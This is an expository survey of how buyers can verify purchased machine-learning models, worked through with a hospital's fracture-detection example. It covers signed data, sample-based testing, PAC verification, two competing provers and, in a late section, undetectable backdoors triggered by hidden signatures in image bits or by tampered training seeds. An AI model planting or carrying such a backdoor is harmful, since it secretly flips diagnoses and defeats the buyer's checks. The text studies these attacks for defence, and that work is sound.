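Suppose the software replaces each block of four pixels with their average. A block with brightness values of 10, 20, 30 and 40 becomes one pixel with a value of 25, and the program checks that $10 + 20 + 30 + 40 = 4 \times 25$. In 2024, Trisha Datta, Binyi Chen and Dan Boneh presented VerITAS, which can prove such edits for photographs of about 30 megapixels.

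Somebody still has to choose which edits to permit. Cropping can remove a fracture, and enough shrinking can blur a hairline fracture until it disappears, even though the image is still labeled "fracture". A rule that allows only one fixed resizing of the whole image gives a dishonest seller fewer options than a rule that allows any crop.

### Data that nobody signed

Most data useful for training has no signature from its source. Even where signing is available, few people may use it. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite studies in which fewer than 2% of the models on Hugging Face used its optional signing feature. Sony charges photographers $24.99 a year for a signing licence, and as of December 2026 the licence doesn't cover video.

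A hospital can sign its old X-rays today, but the signature shows only that the hospital vouches for them now. If somebody altered an X-ray in the archive ten years ago, the hospital would sign the altered version.

A buyer who insists on signatures may therefore get a less accurate model. Suppose only 5,000 of the 100,000 X-rays have signatures. By the formula from the first section, training on one-twentieth as many examples raises the permitted error $\varepsilon$ by a factor of $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5. The seller could train on all 100,000 and prove what share has signatures, but the buyer would then have to trust the seller about where the other 95% came from.

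### Reliable sources

A buyer can use a signature to identify whose error rate applies to a label, but has to learn that error rate in some other way. Without the error rate, the buyer can't use the signature to judge the label's accuracy.

For example, the buyer could ask radiologists it trusts to recheck 299 random records from one clinic. If they find no mistakes, the buyer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the clinic's labels are wrong. Signatures let the buyer reuse this result for other records from the same clinic, whichever seller offers them.

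This works only if the seller can't choose which of the clinic's records to use. Suppose the clinic has signed a million records, and 10,000 of them (1%) have wrong labels. A dishonest seller who can recognise the mistakes could put all 10,000 into a training set of 100,000. Every record would have a valid signature, but 10% of the labels would be wrong. To prevent this, the clinic can sign the root of its whole collection, and the seller can prove that it used every record or a sample picked using public random numbers.

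The buyer can also require two clinics to read each X-ray and sign the same label. If each is wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they agree on a correct label with probability 0.81 and on a wrong one with probability 0.01. Among the labels on which they agree, the share of wrong ones is

$$\frac{0.01}{0.81 + 0.01} \approx 1.2\%.$$

The buyer loses the 18% of X-rays on which the clinics disagree. These probably include many of the hardest cases, so the remaining dataset is easier than real practice. As with any vote among labellers, the calculation fails if both clinics tend to make the same mistakes. Two valid signatures show only that two keys were used, and one person could hold both.

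OpenMined suggests that unknown data owners, such as the other 595 in the breast-cancer example, build a reputation through signed reviews. The first customer trains a model on the hidden data, probably for free, and tests it on a dataset she already trusts. If the model does well, she signs a review and can attach a proof of the model's accuracy. Later customers try the data and add their own reviews, and the price rises.

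Each review should include the commitment to the dataset, or the owner could collect good reviews for one dataset and then sell another. The owner could also create a thousand keys and use them to review its own data. OpenMined proposes that buyers consider only reviewers connected to people they already know, as on a professional network. In its view, such a system can spread a small amount of trust through a whole community but can't create trust from nothing. A review also depends on the reviewer's test cases, so a children's hospital can learn little about growth plates from a review by a clinic that treats only adults.

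## Checking a learned model with a small sample of trusted data

The hospital can test the finished model on X-rays of its own patients without verifying the seller's 100,000 X-rays. The test result depends only on the model's answers, so it holds whether the seller trained on real X-rays, forged ones or none.

### Measuring the loss

Suppose the hospital draws $m$ X-rays at random from its own patients, and its radiologists label them correctly. The hospital runs the model $h$ on each X-ray and calculates the share of wrong answers, $\hat{L}$. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits the chance that this estimate is off by $t$ or more:

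$$\Pr\left[\,|\hat{L} - L_D(h)| \ge t\,\right] \le 2e^{-2mt^2}.$$

To get within two percentage points with 95% confidence, the hospital sets $t = 0.02$ and makes the right-hand side 0.05, which gives

$$m = \frac{\ln 40}{2 \times 0.02^2} \approx 4{,}611.$$

The formula doesn't include the model's size, so a rule with one threshold and a network with a billion weights both need about 4,600 X-rays.

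Hoeffding's inequality holds for every possible loss and every sample size, which makes it cautious. The figure of 385 X-rays in earlier sections comes from the normal approximation, which is less strict and gives smaller samples still if the loss is low:

| Precision, with 95% confidence | Hoeffding's inequality | Normal approximation, any loss | Normal approximation, loss near 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
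| 5 points | 740 | 385 | 140 |
| 2 points | 4,600 | 2,400 | 860 |
| 1 point | 18,400 | 9,600 | 3,500 |

The seller has to commit to the model before seeing the test X-rays, because otherwise it could store the right answers in the model. The hospital can compare several committed models on one sample, because the required sample size grows slowly with the number of models. For 100 models, the 40 in the formula becomes 4,000, and the sample grows to about 10,400 X-rays.

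But if the seller learns each score and adjusts its next model, it can gradually fit the model to the test cases, even without seeing them. Ngo and Kim note that the best methods for answering $k$ questions need a sample roughly proportional to $\sqrt{k}$ when the questions depend on earlier answers, but only $\log k$ when they are fixed in advance.

### Having the seller label the test cases

Reading 4,600 X-rays takes a lot of radiologists' time. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) shows how to shift most of this work to the seller.

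Suppose the seller claims a loss of 10%. The hospital sends the seller 4,600 X-rays without labels. The seller's radiologists read them, and the seller reports that the committed model got 10% of them wrong, listing which ones. The hospital's own radiologists then check 149 cases at random. If the model got at least 12% of the 4,600 X-rays wrong, the seller misreported at least 2% of them, and the checks will find a misreported case with 95% probability. With two more points allowed for sampling error, a seller whose model has a loss of 14% or more would pass less than 10% of the time.

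Let $g$ be the gap between the loss the hospital should accept and the loss it should reject. Couteau and colleagues prove that, unless the loss is close to 0 or 1, the hospital must still collect about $1/g^2$ X-rays but has to evaluate only about $1/g$ of them.

Honest radiologists also disagree. If the two teams differ on 3% of X-rays, the hospital will find four or five disagreements in 149 checks on average, so if it rejects at the first one, it will nearly always reject an honest seller. Another protocol in the paper allows for disagreement, but it works only if $g$ is more than twice the average disagreement, meaning more than six percentage points in this example.

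The hospital could also collect less data if both sides generated the test cases by running the same program on agreed random numbers. It would then need to generate only about $1/g$ cases itself. But the test would measure the loss on generated X-rays, and the hospital wants to know the loss on real patients' X-rays.

### Nearly the best of its class

In the MIT lecture *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, Shafer (2026) imagines a seller who asks $1,000,000 for a model with 80% accuracy. A buyer can confirm the accuracy with a modest sample but still not know whether to accept the model. The seller has done its job if no model of this kind can do better, but it may have used poor data or stopped training early if others reach 95%. Shafer suggests comparing the model with a benchmark.

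The benchmark, written $L_D(\mathcal{H})$, is the lowest loss of any function in the hypothesis class $\mathcal{H}$. If the hospital knew that some function in the class made no mistakes, it would only need to check that $h$ makes few. Usually it doesn't know this, and estimating $L_D(\mathcal{H})$ directly would mean considering every function in the class.

Goldwasser and colleagues introduced PAC verification for this problem. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the usual standard for learning algorithms. The prover and the verifier exchange messages, and at the end the verifier either rejects or accepts a model $h$. For an accuracy $\varepsilon$, a failure probability $\delta$ and a factor $\alpha \ge 1$, the target is

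$$L_D(h) \le \alpha \cdot L_D(\mathcal{H}) + \varepsilon.$$

A protocol must have two properties for every distribution $D$ that it covers:

- **Completeness:** if the prover is honest, the verifier accepts a model that meets the target with probability at least $1 - \delta$.
- **Soundness:** whatever a dishonest prover does, the verifier accepts a model that misses the target with probability at most $\delta$.

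With $\alpha = 1$, an accepted model is $\varepsilon$-good in the sense of the first section. Soundness must hold even against a prover with unlimited computing power, so the definition doesn't rely on the security of hash functions or any other unproven assumption. But an honest prover must be able to do its part with a reasonable amount of data and computation.

### A certificate for one threshold

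Take the class of rules that report a fracture when the width of a gap in the bone, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at least some threshold $t$. The seller offers a rule with a loss of 12%. To show that no other threshold does much better, it sends two numbers, 0.3 and 0.5, and makes two claims about the hospital's patients:

- 10% of cases are fractures with a gap below 0.3.
- 10% of cases have no fracture but a gap above 0.5.

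The rule misses all the fractures in the first group if $t$ is 0.3 or more, and reports a fracture for everybody in the second group if $t$ is lower. Every threshold is therefore wrong on at least 10% of cases, so the seller's rule is within two percentage points of the best threshold. Goldwasser and colleagues call such a message a certificate of loss.

The hospital checks the certificate by counting labelled X-rays. About 6,000 are enough to estimate all three shares (12%, 10% and 10%) to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. Within that margin, the rule's loss could be as high as 14% and the best threshold's as low as 8%, so the hospital can be sure only that the rule's loss is within six points of the best.

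Even with perfect counts, a certificate may prove only half of the true minimum. Suppose the cases are:

| Gap | Label | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Fracture | 6% |
| 0.4 | No fracture | 44% |
| 0.6 | Fracture | 44% |
| 0.8 | No fracture | 6% |

The best threshold lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and has a loss of 12%. But a certificate needs a group of fractures that lies entirely to the left of an equally large group of sound bones, and the largest such groups contain 6% each. The protocol therefore guarantees only a loss of at most about twice the best ($\alpha = 2$). It also saves no samples, because learning a single threshold takes about as many as checking the certificate.

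### Many thresholds at once

The saving appears when the model has many thresholds. Suppose it uses a different threshold for each of $d$ groups of patients, such as one group for each combination of body part, age band and scanner. This class of models has VC dimension $d$, so learning it takes a number of samples proportional to $d$.

The seller sends one certificate for each group. The groups don't overlap, so the losses proved by the certificates can be added together. With 10,000 groups, a few thousand X-rays would leave most groups with no cases, so the hospital can't check each certificate separately. But together the certificates describe one distribution over 20,001 categories, with two for the two kinds of forced error in each group and one for everything else. The hospital can compare its sample with this claimed distribution using an identity test, which counts matching pairs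 and needs only about $\sqrt{d}$ samples.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that without the prover's help, even deciding whether any choice of $d$ thresholds has a low loss takes at least about $d/\log d$ samples.

The original protocol depends too heavily on the accuracy $\varepsilon$ to be practical. *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* (Mutreja and Shafer, 2026; results first presented at a conference in 2023) improved this dependence and removed the factor of 2. Its protocol covers rules that report a fracture if a measurement falls in any of $d$ intervals.

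The seller divides the scale into small cells that each contain an equal share of cases, and sends a table of the share of fractures and non-fractures in each cell. A rule with three intervals has six endpoints, so with 1,000 cells, the endpoints fall in at most six cells, which contain at most 0.6% of cases. The rule gives a single answer throughout every other cell, so the table determines its loss there. Once an identity test has confirmed the table, the hospital can compute a nearly optimal rule from it without further samples.

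Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026), in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, improved the dependence on accuracy again. The table below compares the protocols for $d = 10{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, leaving out constant factors and the factor for confidence:

| Method | Guarantee | Formula | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning without a prover | Best loss plus $\varepsilon$ | $d/\varepsilon^2$ | 1 million |
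| Goldwasser and colleagues | Twice the best loss plus $\varepsilon$ | $\sqrt{d}\,\log d/\varepsilon^6$ | 920 million |
| Mutreja and Shafer | Best loss plus $\varepsilon$ | $\sqrt{d}/\varepsilon^{2.5}$ | 32,000 |
| Bun and colleagues | Best loss plus $\varepsilon$ | $\sqrt{d}/\varepsilon^2$ | 10,000 |

At this accuracy, the 2020 protocol would need fewer samples than learning only if $d$ exceeded about 60 billion.

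### Comparing only the events that matter

An ordinary identity test looks for any difference between two distributions, which is hopeless for images because no two are the same. Bun and colleagues restrict the test to a family $\mathcal{F}$ of yes-or-no functions and define the fooling distance

$$d_{\mathcal{F}}(P, Q) = \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \left|\Pr_P[f = 1] - \Pr_Q[f = 1]\right|.$$

If $\mathcal{F}$ contained every possible function, this would be the total variation distance. For PAC verification, $\mathcal{F}$ needs to contain only the events "model $h$ gives a wrong answer", one for each $h$ in the class. If two distributions are close on all these events, every model in the class has nearly the same loss under both.

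The seller sends a description of $D$ and a model that is nearly optimal for it. The hospital tests whether its own cases match the description on these events, then calculates from the description whether the model is nearly optimal. If $\mathcal{F}$ has VC dimension $d$, about $d/\varepsilon^2$ samples are enough for the test, however many images are possible. Learning a model directly would take no more samples than this, so using fewer requires a test designed for the particular class.

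Bun and colleagues obtain the first such saving for rules that use several measurements. For unions of $k$ separate rectangles, the number of samples grows as $k^{6/7}(\log k)^n$ instead of $k$, where $n$ is the number of measurements. With ten million rectangles and $n = 2$, $k^{6/7}$ is a tenth of $k$, but the logarithmic factor is about 260, which more than cancels the saving even before the large factor for accuracy is included.

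### Hiding known answers among the questions

The protocols so far reduce the number of samples the verifier needs. Query delegation lets a verifier that has only random samples benefit from a prover that can find the label of any input it chooses.

The standard examples are functions of $n$ yes-or-no findings. A parity function picks a set $T$ of findings and reports whether an odd number of them are present. Any function of the findings that takes the values 1 and $-1$ is a weighted sum of parities:

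$$f(x) = \sum_{T} \hat{f}(T)\,(-1)^{\sum_{i \in T} x_i}.$$

A function is Fourier-sparse if only a few of the weights $\hat{f}(T)$ are nonzero. A buyer who knew which sets have large weights could estimate each weight from random samples. But 40 findings can form about a trillion sets, and researchers widely believe that nobody can efficiently find the sets with large weights from random samples when some labels are wrong.

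Choosing the inputs makes this much easier. Suppose the label is the parity of findings 1 and 3. Changing either of them in any input changes the label, and changing any other finding does not. Comparing an input's label with those of its 40 altered versions, each with one finding changed, therefore reveals which findings determine the label. If the labels are noisy, one can repeat the comparison at many inputs and take the majority result for each finding. Random samples don't help, because they almost never contain two inputs that differ in exactly one finding.

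The buyer in the protocol of Goldwasser and colleagues asks the seller for these labels and catches lies as follows:

1. The buyer takes some random inputs whose labels it knows, secretly picks one finding, and flips that finding in each input.
2. It sends the seller a scrambled description of a larger set that contains the flipped inputs.
3. The seller must return labels for $n$ versions of this set, each with a different finding flipped.
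4. In one of the $n$ versions, the second flip cancels the first and restores the buyer's original inputs. The buyer compares the seller's labels for them with the ones it already knows.

The seller can't tell which version contains the known inputs. It could lie in only one version and hope the known inputs are in another, so the buyer repeats the procedure many times with new choices.

The same idea can reduce the number of trusted labels needed for an ordinary class of models. The hospital mixes a few X-rays that its radiologists have already read into a large unlabelled collection, and has the seller label everything. If the seller's labels agree with the known ones, the hospital can use the whole collection to find the best model in the class, provided it has an efficient algorithm for doing so. The hospital still has to collect as many X-rays as it would need to learn a model without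 the seller, but its radiologists read far fewer of them.

Gur, Jahanara and colleagues (2024), in *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning*, further reduced the number of samples the buyer needs. For Fourier-sparse functions, that number grows with $n$ in the 2020 protocol but depends only on the number of large weights and the accuracy in the newer one. For functions that depend on only $k$ of the $n$ findings, the buyer needs about $2^k$ examples at a fixed accuracy. With $k = 10$, that is about 1,000 examples, whether there are 40 findings or 40,000. They also cover functions computed by certain shallow circuits, but for these the guaranteed loss can exceed the best by a factor that grows slowly with $n$.

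All these results for functions of findings assume that every combination of findings is equally likely, which is not true of patients. The seller must also be able to label inputs that no patient has ever produced. If the inputs were the pixels of an X-ray, most of these queries would be pictures of random noise, which a radiologist couldn't label.

### How much a prover can save

Mutreja and Shafer prove that for every class of VC dimension $d$, a protocol that works for all distributions needs at least about $\sqrt{d}/\varepsilon^2$ labelled samples. A prover can therefore reduce the number of samples by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$ at best.

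To see why, take $d$ types of case on which the class can produce every pattern of labels. In world A, each label is a fair coin toss, so every model has a loss of 50%. In world B, each type has a hidden preferred label that comes up 60% of the time, so the best model has a loss of 40%. A dishonest seller in world B can offer a useless model and act as an honest seller would in world A. The hospital learns nothing from a type it sees only once, because the preferred labels are random. When it sees a type twice, the two labels agree 50% of the time in world A and 52% of the time in world B. The hospital needs many repeats, and they start to appear only after about $\sqrt{d}$ samples.

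This bound is a serious obstacle for large models. For a class with a VC dimension of ten million and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the hospital would need about 8 million X-rays, again ignoring constants. Measuring the same model's loss to within two percentage points would still take 4,600 X-rays.

Gur and colleagues show that if the honest prover may use unlimited resources, a constant number of labelled examples is enough for any class. This doesn't contradict the square-root bound, because they assume that each input always has the same label, whereas in the worlds above the same type of case can have either label.

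For some classes, a prover hardly reduces the number of samples the hospital needs. Goldwasser and colleagues construct a class with about $d^2$ possible inputs, in which every model answers "fracture" for exactly half of the inputs. Suppose every patient has a fracture. The best model is then the one that answers "no fracture" on the rarest inputs, so the hospital has to learn which inputs are rare. That takes about $d$ samples with or without a prover. The result applies only if the accepted model must belong to the class, because otherwise the hospital could use a program that always answers "fracture".

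### Comparing the model with a training algorithm

Developers of neural networks rarely know how close their models are to the best in the class. Mutreja and Shafer therefore propose a more practical benchmark, in which the model must be nearly as good, on average, as the output of a named algorithm $A$ with access to the buyer's population:

$$L_D(h) \le \mathbb{E}\left[L_D(h_A)\right] + \varepsilon.$$

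Some algorithms use the data only through statistical queries, which are requests for the average of some quantity over $D$. Gradient descent can work this way, since each step needs the average slope of the loss. Each query depends on earlier answers, so an algorithm that makes $k$ queries needs about $\sqrt{k}$ samples if it reuses its data.

Ngo and Kim's certificates use this. The seller publishes the model with a list of all $k$ answers. The buyer reruns the algorithm using the listed answers, to see which queries it makes and whether it produces the model. This fixes all the queries before the buyer looks at its data, so it can check them together on one sample. To check 10,000 averages of values between 0 and 1, each to within 0.02, the buyer needs about 16,000 samples by Hoeffding's inequality. Running the algorithm on data would take about 250,000 samples, ignoring constants and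 logarithmic factors.

A network with ten million weights needs ten million averages per step, or 100 billion over 10,000 steps. The buyer's sample grows only to about 36,000, but the certificate would contain all 100 billion averages, and the buyer would have to repeat roughly as much computation as the original training. The training would also have to work despite an error of up to 0.02 in every average, and that error may be larger than the slopes themselves.

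Herman and Rothblum's protocol can instead verify empirical risk minimisation, which means choosing the model with the fewest errors on a given dataset. For a dataset of $N$ labelled examples, the buyer draws about $\sqrt{N}/\varepsilon^2$ of them at random and checks that no model in the class does much better than the seller's on the whole dataset. This works for any polynomial-time algorithm for empirical risk minimisation, assuming that hash collisions are hard to find. But with the seller's 100,000 X-rays and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the hospital would have to see about 32,000 confidential records. It would also learn only that the model suits the seller's dataset, which may not represent the hospital's patients.

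### Small groups and new patients

A low average loss can hide a high loss in a small group. If 2% of the hospital's patients are infants, 4,600 random X-rays include about 92 of them. By Hoeffding's inequality, the hospital can then estimate the loss for infants only to within 14 points. To get within two points, it would have to test about 230,000 random patients or collect 4,600 X-rays of infants.

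The measured loss also applies only to the population the hospital sampled. If the hospital opens a children's clinic or replaces its scanners, it needs a new sample, which it can also use to recheck a certificate of the kind Ngo and Kim propose. If the check fails, the certificate doesn't fit the new population, but the model may still work there.

### Undetectable backdoors

Random testing is weakest against a seller who plants bad behaviour on inputs that almost never occur by chance. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that buys a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on ordinary applications and finds it accurate. But the seller has built in a backdoor and charges applicants for showing them how to change a few digits of the requested amount so that the model always approves the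 loan.

Their first construction uses a digital signature. For X-rays, it could work like this. An image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has a million lowest bits, each of which changes a pixel's brightness by one level out of 256. The seller's model reads 2,048 of these bits as a signature $\sigma(z)$ on the rest of the image, $m(z)$, and gives the answer

$$\tilde{h}(z) = \begin{cases} \text{the opposite of } h(z) & \text{if } \mathrm{Verify}(k, m(z), \sigma(z)) = 1, \\ h(z) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

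The seller can use the secret key to reverse any patient's diagnosis by making invisible changes to the image. Anyone else who found an input on which $\tilde{h}$ and $h$ differ would have forged a signature. The hospital could therefore test 4.6 billion X-rays instead of 4,600 and still never trigger the backdoor. Even if the hospital saw some of the altered images, it couldn't make a new one.

An expert who examined the weights might notice the signature check, and a proof of training would probably expose it, since ordinary training doesn't produce such a check. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also describe a backdoor that survives both kinds of inspection. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that trains a simple classifier on randomly generated features of the input. The seller runs the prescribed training program on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers.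 Under a standard assumption about hard problems on lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), no efficient program can tell the resulting model from a clean one, even with all the weights and training data. They construct a similar backdoor for a neural network with one hidden layer, but leave open whether other popular training methods allow one.

A proof of training protects against this only if the buyer helps choose the seed. The buyer must also specify the training program, because a seller hired for its expertise could otherwise choose a program that suits its backdoor.

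Further training may not remove a backdoor either. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show how to make the signature-based version survive gradient descent. Adding random noise to each X-ray before the model processes it can disrupt small changes, but a seller who knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor that withstands it.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a buyer might remove a backdoor that it can't detect. The paper compares this to washing your hands without checking for germs, an analogy it credits to Or Zamir.

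The idea comes from older work on programs that correct their own errors. Suppose a program $P$ adds and subtracts modulo 100 but gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To add 20 and 30, the user picks a random number, say 47, and asks for three other results:

$$20 + 47 = 67, \qquad 30 - 47 = 83, \qquad 67 + 83 = 50 \pmod{100}.$$

All three are right about 61% of the time. If the user repeats this 101 times with a fresh random number each time, the most common answer is right about 99% of the time. The user doesn't need to find out which inputs cause errors.

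The same method works on a model if the true labels have a suitable structure. Suppose the buyer knows that the correct answer is a linear function of two measurements, such as $3x_1 + 2x_2$, but doesn't know the coefficients. To evaluate the suspicious input $(4, 1)$, the buyer splits it at random into $(1, 5)$ and $(3, -4)$. An accurate model returns 13 and 1, which add up to the correct answer, 14. A backdoor at $(4, 1)$ has no effect, because the model never receives that input.

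The full construction chooses random inputs that each look like an ordinary draw from the population, because the model is usually right on such inputs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that such methods work when the true labels are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain functions of yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees. The buyer doesn't need to see the model's weights. The result is nearly the same whether or not the original model had a backdoor, so the seller can't influence it much.

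The hospital can't use this for fractures, because nobody knows how to calculate the label of one X-ray from the labels of unrelated ones. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also show that no such method works for every population. They describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could help with real models.

### The source of the trusted sample

Every test in this section assumes that the hospital's own labels are correct. Suppose its radiologists mislabel 3% of the test cases, independently of the model's mistakes. A model with a true loss of 10% will then appear to have a loss of

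$$0.1 \times 0.97 + 0.9 \times 0.03 = 12.4\%.$$

In general, false labels can make the measured loss wrong by up to the share of labels that are false, on top of the sampling error. A larger sample reduces only the sampling error.

The hospital could choose test patients at random and then arrange a reliable diagnosis for each of them. This is better than relying on follow-up scans. Those scans would improve the labels, since a healing fracture usually shows new bone within weeks, but patients who return for a second scan tend to have more serious injuries, so they are not a random sample.

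Collecting the sample also takes time. A hospital that takes 50 suitable X-rays a day would need about three months to collect 4,600, and several X-rays of the same patient shouldn't count as separate cases. Couteau and colleagues acknowledge that fresh, independent samples are very hard to guarantee, and consider it most reasonable to assume them when the evaluator collects data directly at the source. If the hospital buys test cases from clinics that sign their records, it still has to find out how accurate those clinics are and whether their patients resemble its own.

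## Using two competing provers

A hospital that is choosing between two sellers can use each of them to check the other. Canetti and colleagues call this refereed learning. Seller 1 offers a model $h_1$ and seller 2 offers $h_2$. At least one of the sellers is honest, but the hospital doesn't know which. An honest seller follows the protocol and gives correct answers, even if they help its rival's model win. With high probability, the hospital should choose a model $h$ that satisfies

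$$L_D(h) \le \alpha \cdot \min\big(L_D(h_1), L_D(h_2)\big) + \eta.$$

The chosen model's loss can be up to $\alpha$ times the better model's loss, plus some percentage points set by $\eta$. If both models are poor, the hospital only learns which one is less poor.

### Settling one disagreement

Suppose the hospital wants a model within two percentage points of the better one, so $\alpha = 1$ and $\eta = 0.02$. By Hoeffding's inequality, it needs about 15,000 random X-rays to choose correctly with 95% confidence. It sends them unlabeled to both sellers, and each returns a label for every X-ray.

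If the sellers give an X-ray the same label, the label must be right, because one of them is honest. If they disagree anywhere, the hospital finds the correct label for one disputed X-ray, for example by giving that patient a CT scan. Whoever got that label wrong is dishonest, so the hospital uses the other seller's labels for all 15,000 X-rays and counts each model's mistakes.

The hospital therefore needs only one true label. If a single seller labelled the X-rays, the hospital would have to check about 150 of them itself.

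### Cases on which the models disagree

X-rays on which the two models agree don't help the hospital choose between them. Suppose $h_1$ has a loss of 5% and $h_2$ a loss of 10%, and both are wrong on the same 3% of cases. Then $h_1$ alone is wrong on 2% of cases and $h_2$ alone on 7%, so the models disagree on 9% of cases, and $h_1$ is right on 78% of those. If they had no mistakes in common, they would disagree on 15% of cases and $h_1$ would be right on 67% of those.

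In general, if one model's loss is more than $1 + \varepsilon$ times the other's, the better model is wrong on less than a share $1/(2 + \varepsilon)$ of the disagreements. The hospital can therefore take a random sample of disagreements and choose the model that is right more often. By Hoeffding's inequality, 95% confidence takes:

| Chosen model's loss is at most | Disagreements to label |
|---|---|
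| 2 times the better one's | 54 |
| 1.5 times | 150 |
| 1.1 times | 2,640 |
| 1.01 times | 242,000 |

These numbers don't depend on how small the losses are. But the hospital first has to find the disagreements. If the models disagree on 2% of cases, it has to run them on about 2,700 X-rays to find 54 disagreements. If they disagree on less than 2%, their losses differ by less than two percentage points, and the hospital can pick either. Overall, the chosen model's loss is guaranteed to be at most two percentage points more than twice the better model's loss, which is a weaker guarantee than the one from 15,000 X-rays.

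A hospital that needs only 54 labels could read those X-rays itself. The sellers' help matters more when disagreements are rare. If the models disagreed on one case in a million, the hospital would need about 54 million X-rays to find 54 disagreements.

### Finding the false half of a sum

Canetti and colleagues avoid this search with a protocol called certifiable sum. It lets the hospital verify a total over every possible input, even if there are too many inputs to add up.

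Suppose each case consists of three yes-or-no findings, so there are eight possible inputs. Let $t(x)$ be the share of patients with findings $x$ if the models disagree on $x$, and zero if they agree:

| Findings $x$ | Share of patients | Do the models disagree? | $t(x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 40% | No | 0 |
| 001 | 6% | Yes | 6% |
| 010 | 14% | No | 0 |
| 011 | 2% | Yes | 2% |
| 100 | 15% | No | 0 |
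| 101 | 3% | Yes | 3% |
| 110 | 9% | Yes | 9% |
| 111 | 11% | No | 0 |

The models disagree on 20% of patients, but seller 1 claims that it is 26%. It must also state the subtotals for the two halves of the table, and the hospital checks that they add up to 26%. At least one subtotal must then be false, and seller 2 points to it. Seller 1 splits that half in the same way, and the process continues until one input is left:

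| Round | Claim | Seller 1's split | True split | Seller 2 points to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 8% + 18% | 8% + 12% | Inputs starting with 1 |
| 2 | 18% | 3% + 15% | 3% + 9% | Inputs starting with 11 |
| 3 | 15% | 9% + 6% | 9% + 0% | 111 |

Seller 1 has now claimed that $t(111)$ is 6%. The hospital runs both models on 111, sees that they agree, and rejects the claim. If seller 1 had put the error elsewhere in the table, seller 2 would have traced it there.

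A dishonest seller 2 can't discredit a true total. An honest seller 1 states the correct sums for whichever halves seller 2 picks, so the final check succeeds. The hospital runs the protocol once for each seller's claim and accepts a total that passes the final check. With 40 findings there are about a trillion inputs, but the hospital needs only 40 rounds and one final check for each seller.

A single check is enough because there is a rival prover. Couteau and colleagues' protocol for evaluators who disagree also splits a claimed sum, but it has only one prover, so the verifier follows a random path down to one case. If the claimed average is two percentage points too high, one run can have as little as a 2% chance of catching the error.

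### Drawing a random disagreement

The hospital can draw random disagreements the same way it drew samples from a committed distribution, by finding where a running total passes a random number. If the number is 9.5 out of a total of 20, the running total of $t$ passes it at 101, rising from 8 to 11. The hospital confirms the 8 with certifiable sum and looks up $t(101)$ itself.

The hospital then obtains the true labels of the sampled inputs and chooses the model with fewer mistakes. This gives $\alpha = 1 + \varepsilon$ and $\eta = 0$ for any population whose probabilities the parties can look up. If the sellers can also find true labels, the hospital can have them answer all its questions and settle the first disagreement itself, so it needs at most one lookup in total. Canetti and colleagues say that with a single prover, the same precision would require the true labels of almost all possible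 inputs.

Comparing models by the number of mistakes they make can mislead when their answers are numbers instead of yes or no. Suppose two models estimate the bone age of 1,000 children. The first is off by one month for ten children, and the second is off by 100 months for one other child. The models disagree on 11 children, and the second model is right about ten of them, but its total error is ten times as large.

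To correct for this, the hospital samples inputs in proportion to how far apart the models' answers are, so it picks the child with the 100-month error 91% of the time. For each sampled child, it calculates each model's share of the two models' combined error. It then chooses the model with the lower average share.

The guarantee is weaker, with $\alpha = 3 + \varepsilon$. If one model's average error is more than three times the other's, their answers must differ on average by more than twice the smaller average error. The better model's average share is then below one half. This argument doesn't work when the ratio between the errors is smaller.

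### What the sellers must compute

To state the sums, a seller has to know $t$ for every possible input. This is feasible when the input is 20 or 30 findings. But the million-pixel X-ray described earlier has eight million bits, so the seller would have to add up $2^{8{,}000{,}000}$ numbers.

No protocol can avoid this in general when $\eta = 0$. Researchers widely believe that deciding whether any setting of $d$ yes-or-no variables makes a logical formula true takes exponential time in the worst case. Such a formula can be used to define two models. One outputs "yes" if the formula is true and the first variable is "yes", and the other outputs "yes" if the formula is true and the first variable is "no". The correct function is one of these two models, chosen at random.

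If some setting of the variables makes the formula true, the models differ and only the one designated as the truth has zero loss, so the protocol must choose it with high probability. If no setting works, both models always output "no", and the protocol can only be right half the time. Running it repeatedly therefore reveals whether the formula has a solution, so either the sellers or the buyer must do about as much work as solving the original problem.

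Canetti and colleagues give one case in which the sellers' work is manageable. It requires all combinations of findings to be equally likely and each model to depend on only $j$ findings. With $j = 10$, each seller must consider about a million combinations, however many findings there are. But the sellers may not reduce the buyer's work by much, because the lower bound for a buyer working without them is only about $2^j$ steps, or 1,000.

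The hospital must also be able to look up how common any input is, which nobody knows for future patients. Suppose $h_1$ is wrong only about infants' elbows and $h_2$ only about infants' wrists. In one possible population, 1% of patients are elbow cases and none are wrist cases, and the reverse is true in the other. Even if the hospital knows the correct label for every input, a dishonest seller can describe the wrong population. The hospital can't tell who is lying until it sees one of these infants, so, as with the growth plates, it needs 299 patients for a 95% chance of seeing one.

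In general, without such a lookup, the hospital needs at least about $1/\eta$ samples, as does a buyer who sees true labels only for random cases. If $\eta = 0$, no number of samples is enough. The simple protocol with 15,000 X-rays is therefore more realistic for the hospital.

### When both sellers are wrong

The simple protocol accepts any label on which the sellers agree, so it fails if they make the same mistake. Suppose growth plates make up 10% of a children's hospital's X-rays, and both sellers' radiologists think they are fractures. The model $h_1$ makes this mistake too, while $h_2$ doesn't:

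| Model | Mistakes on growth plates | Other mistakes | True loss | Loss by the sellers' labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 10% | 5% | 15% | 5% |
| $h_2$ | 0% | 6% | 6% | 16% |

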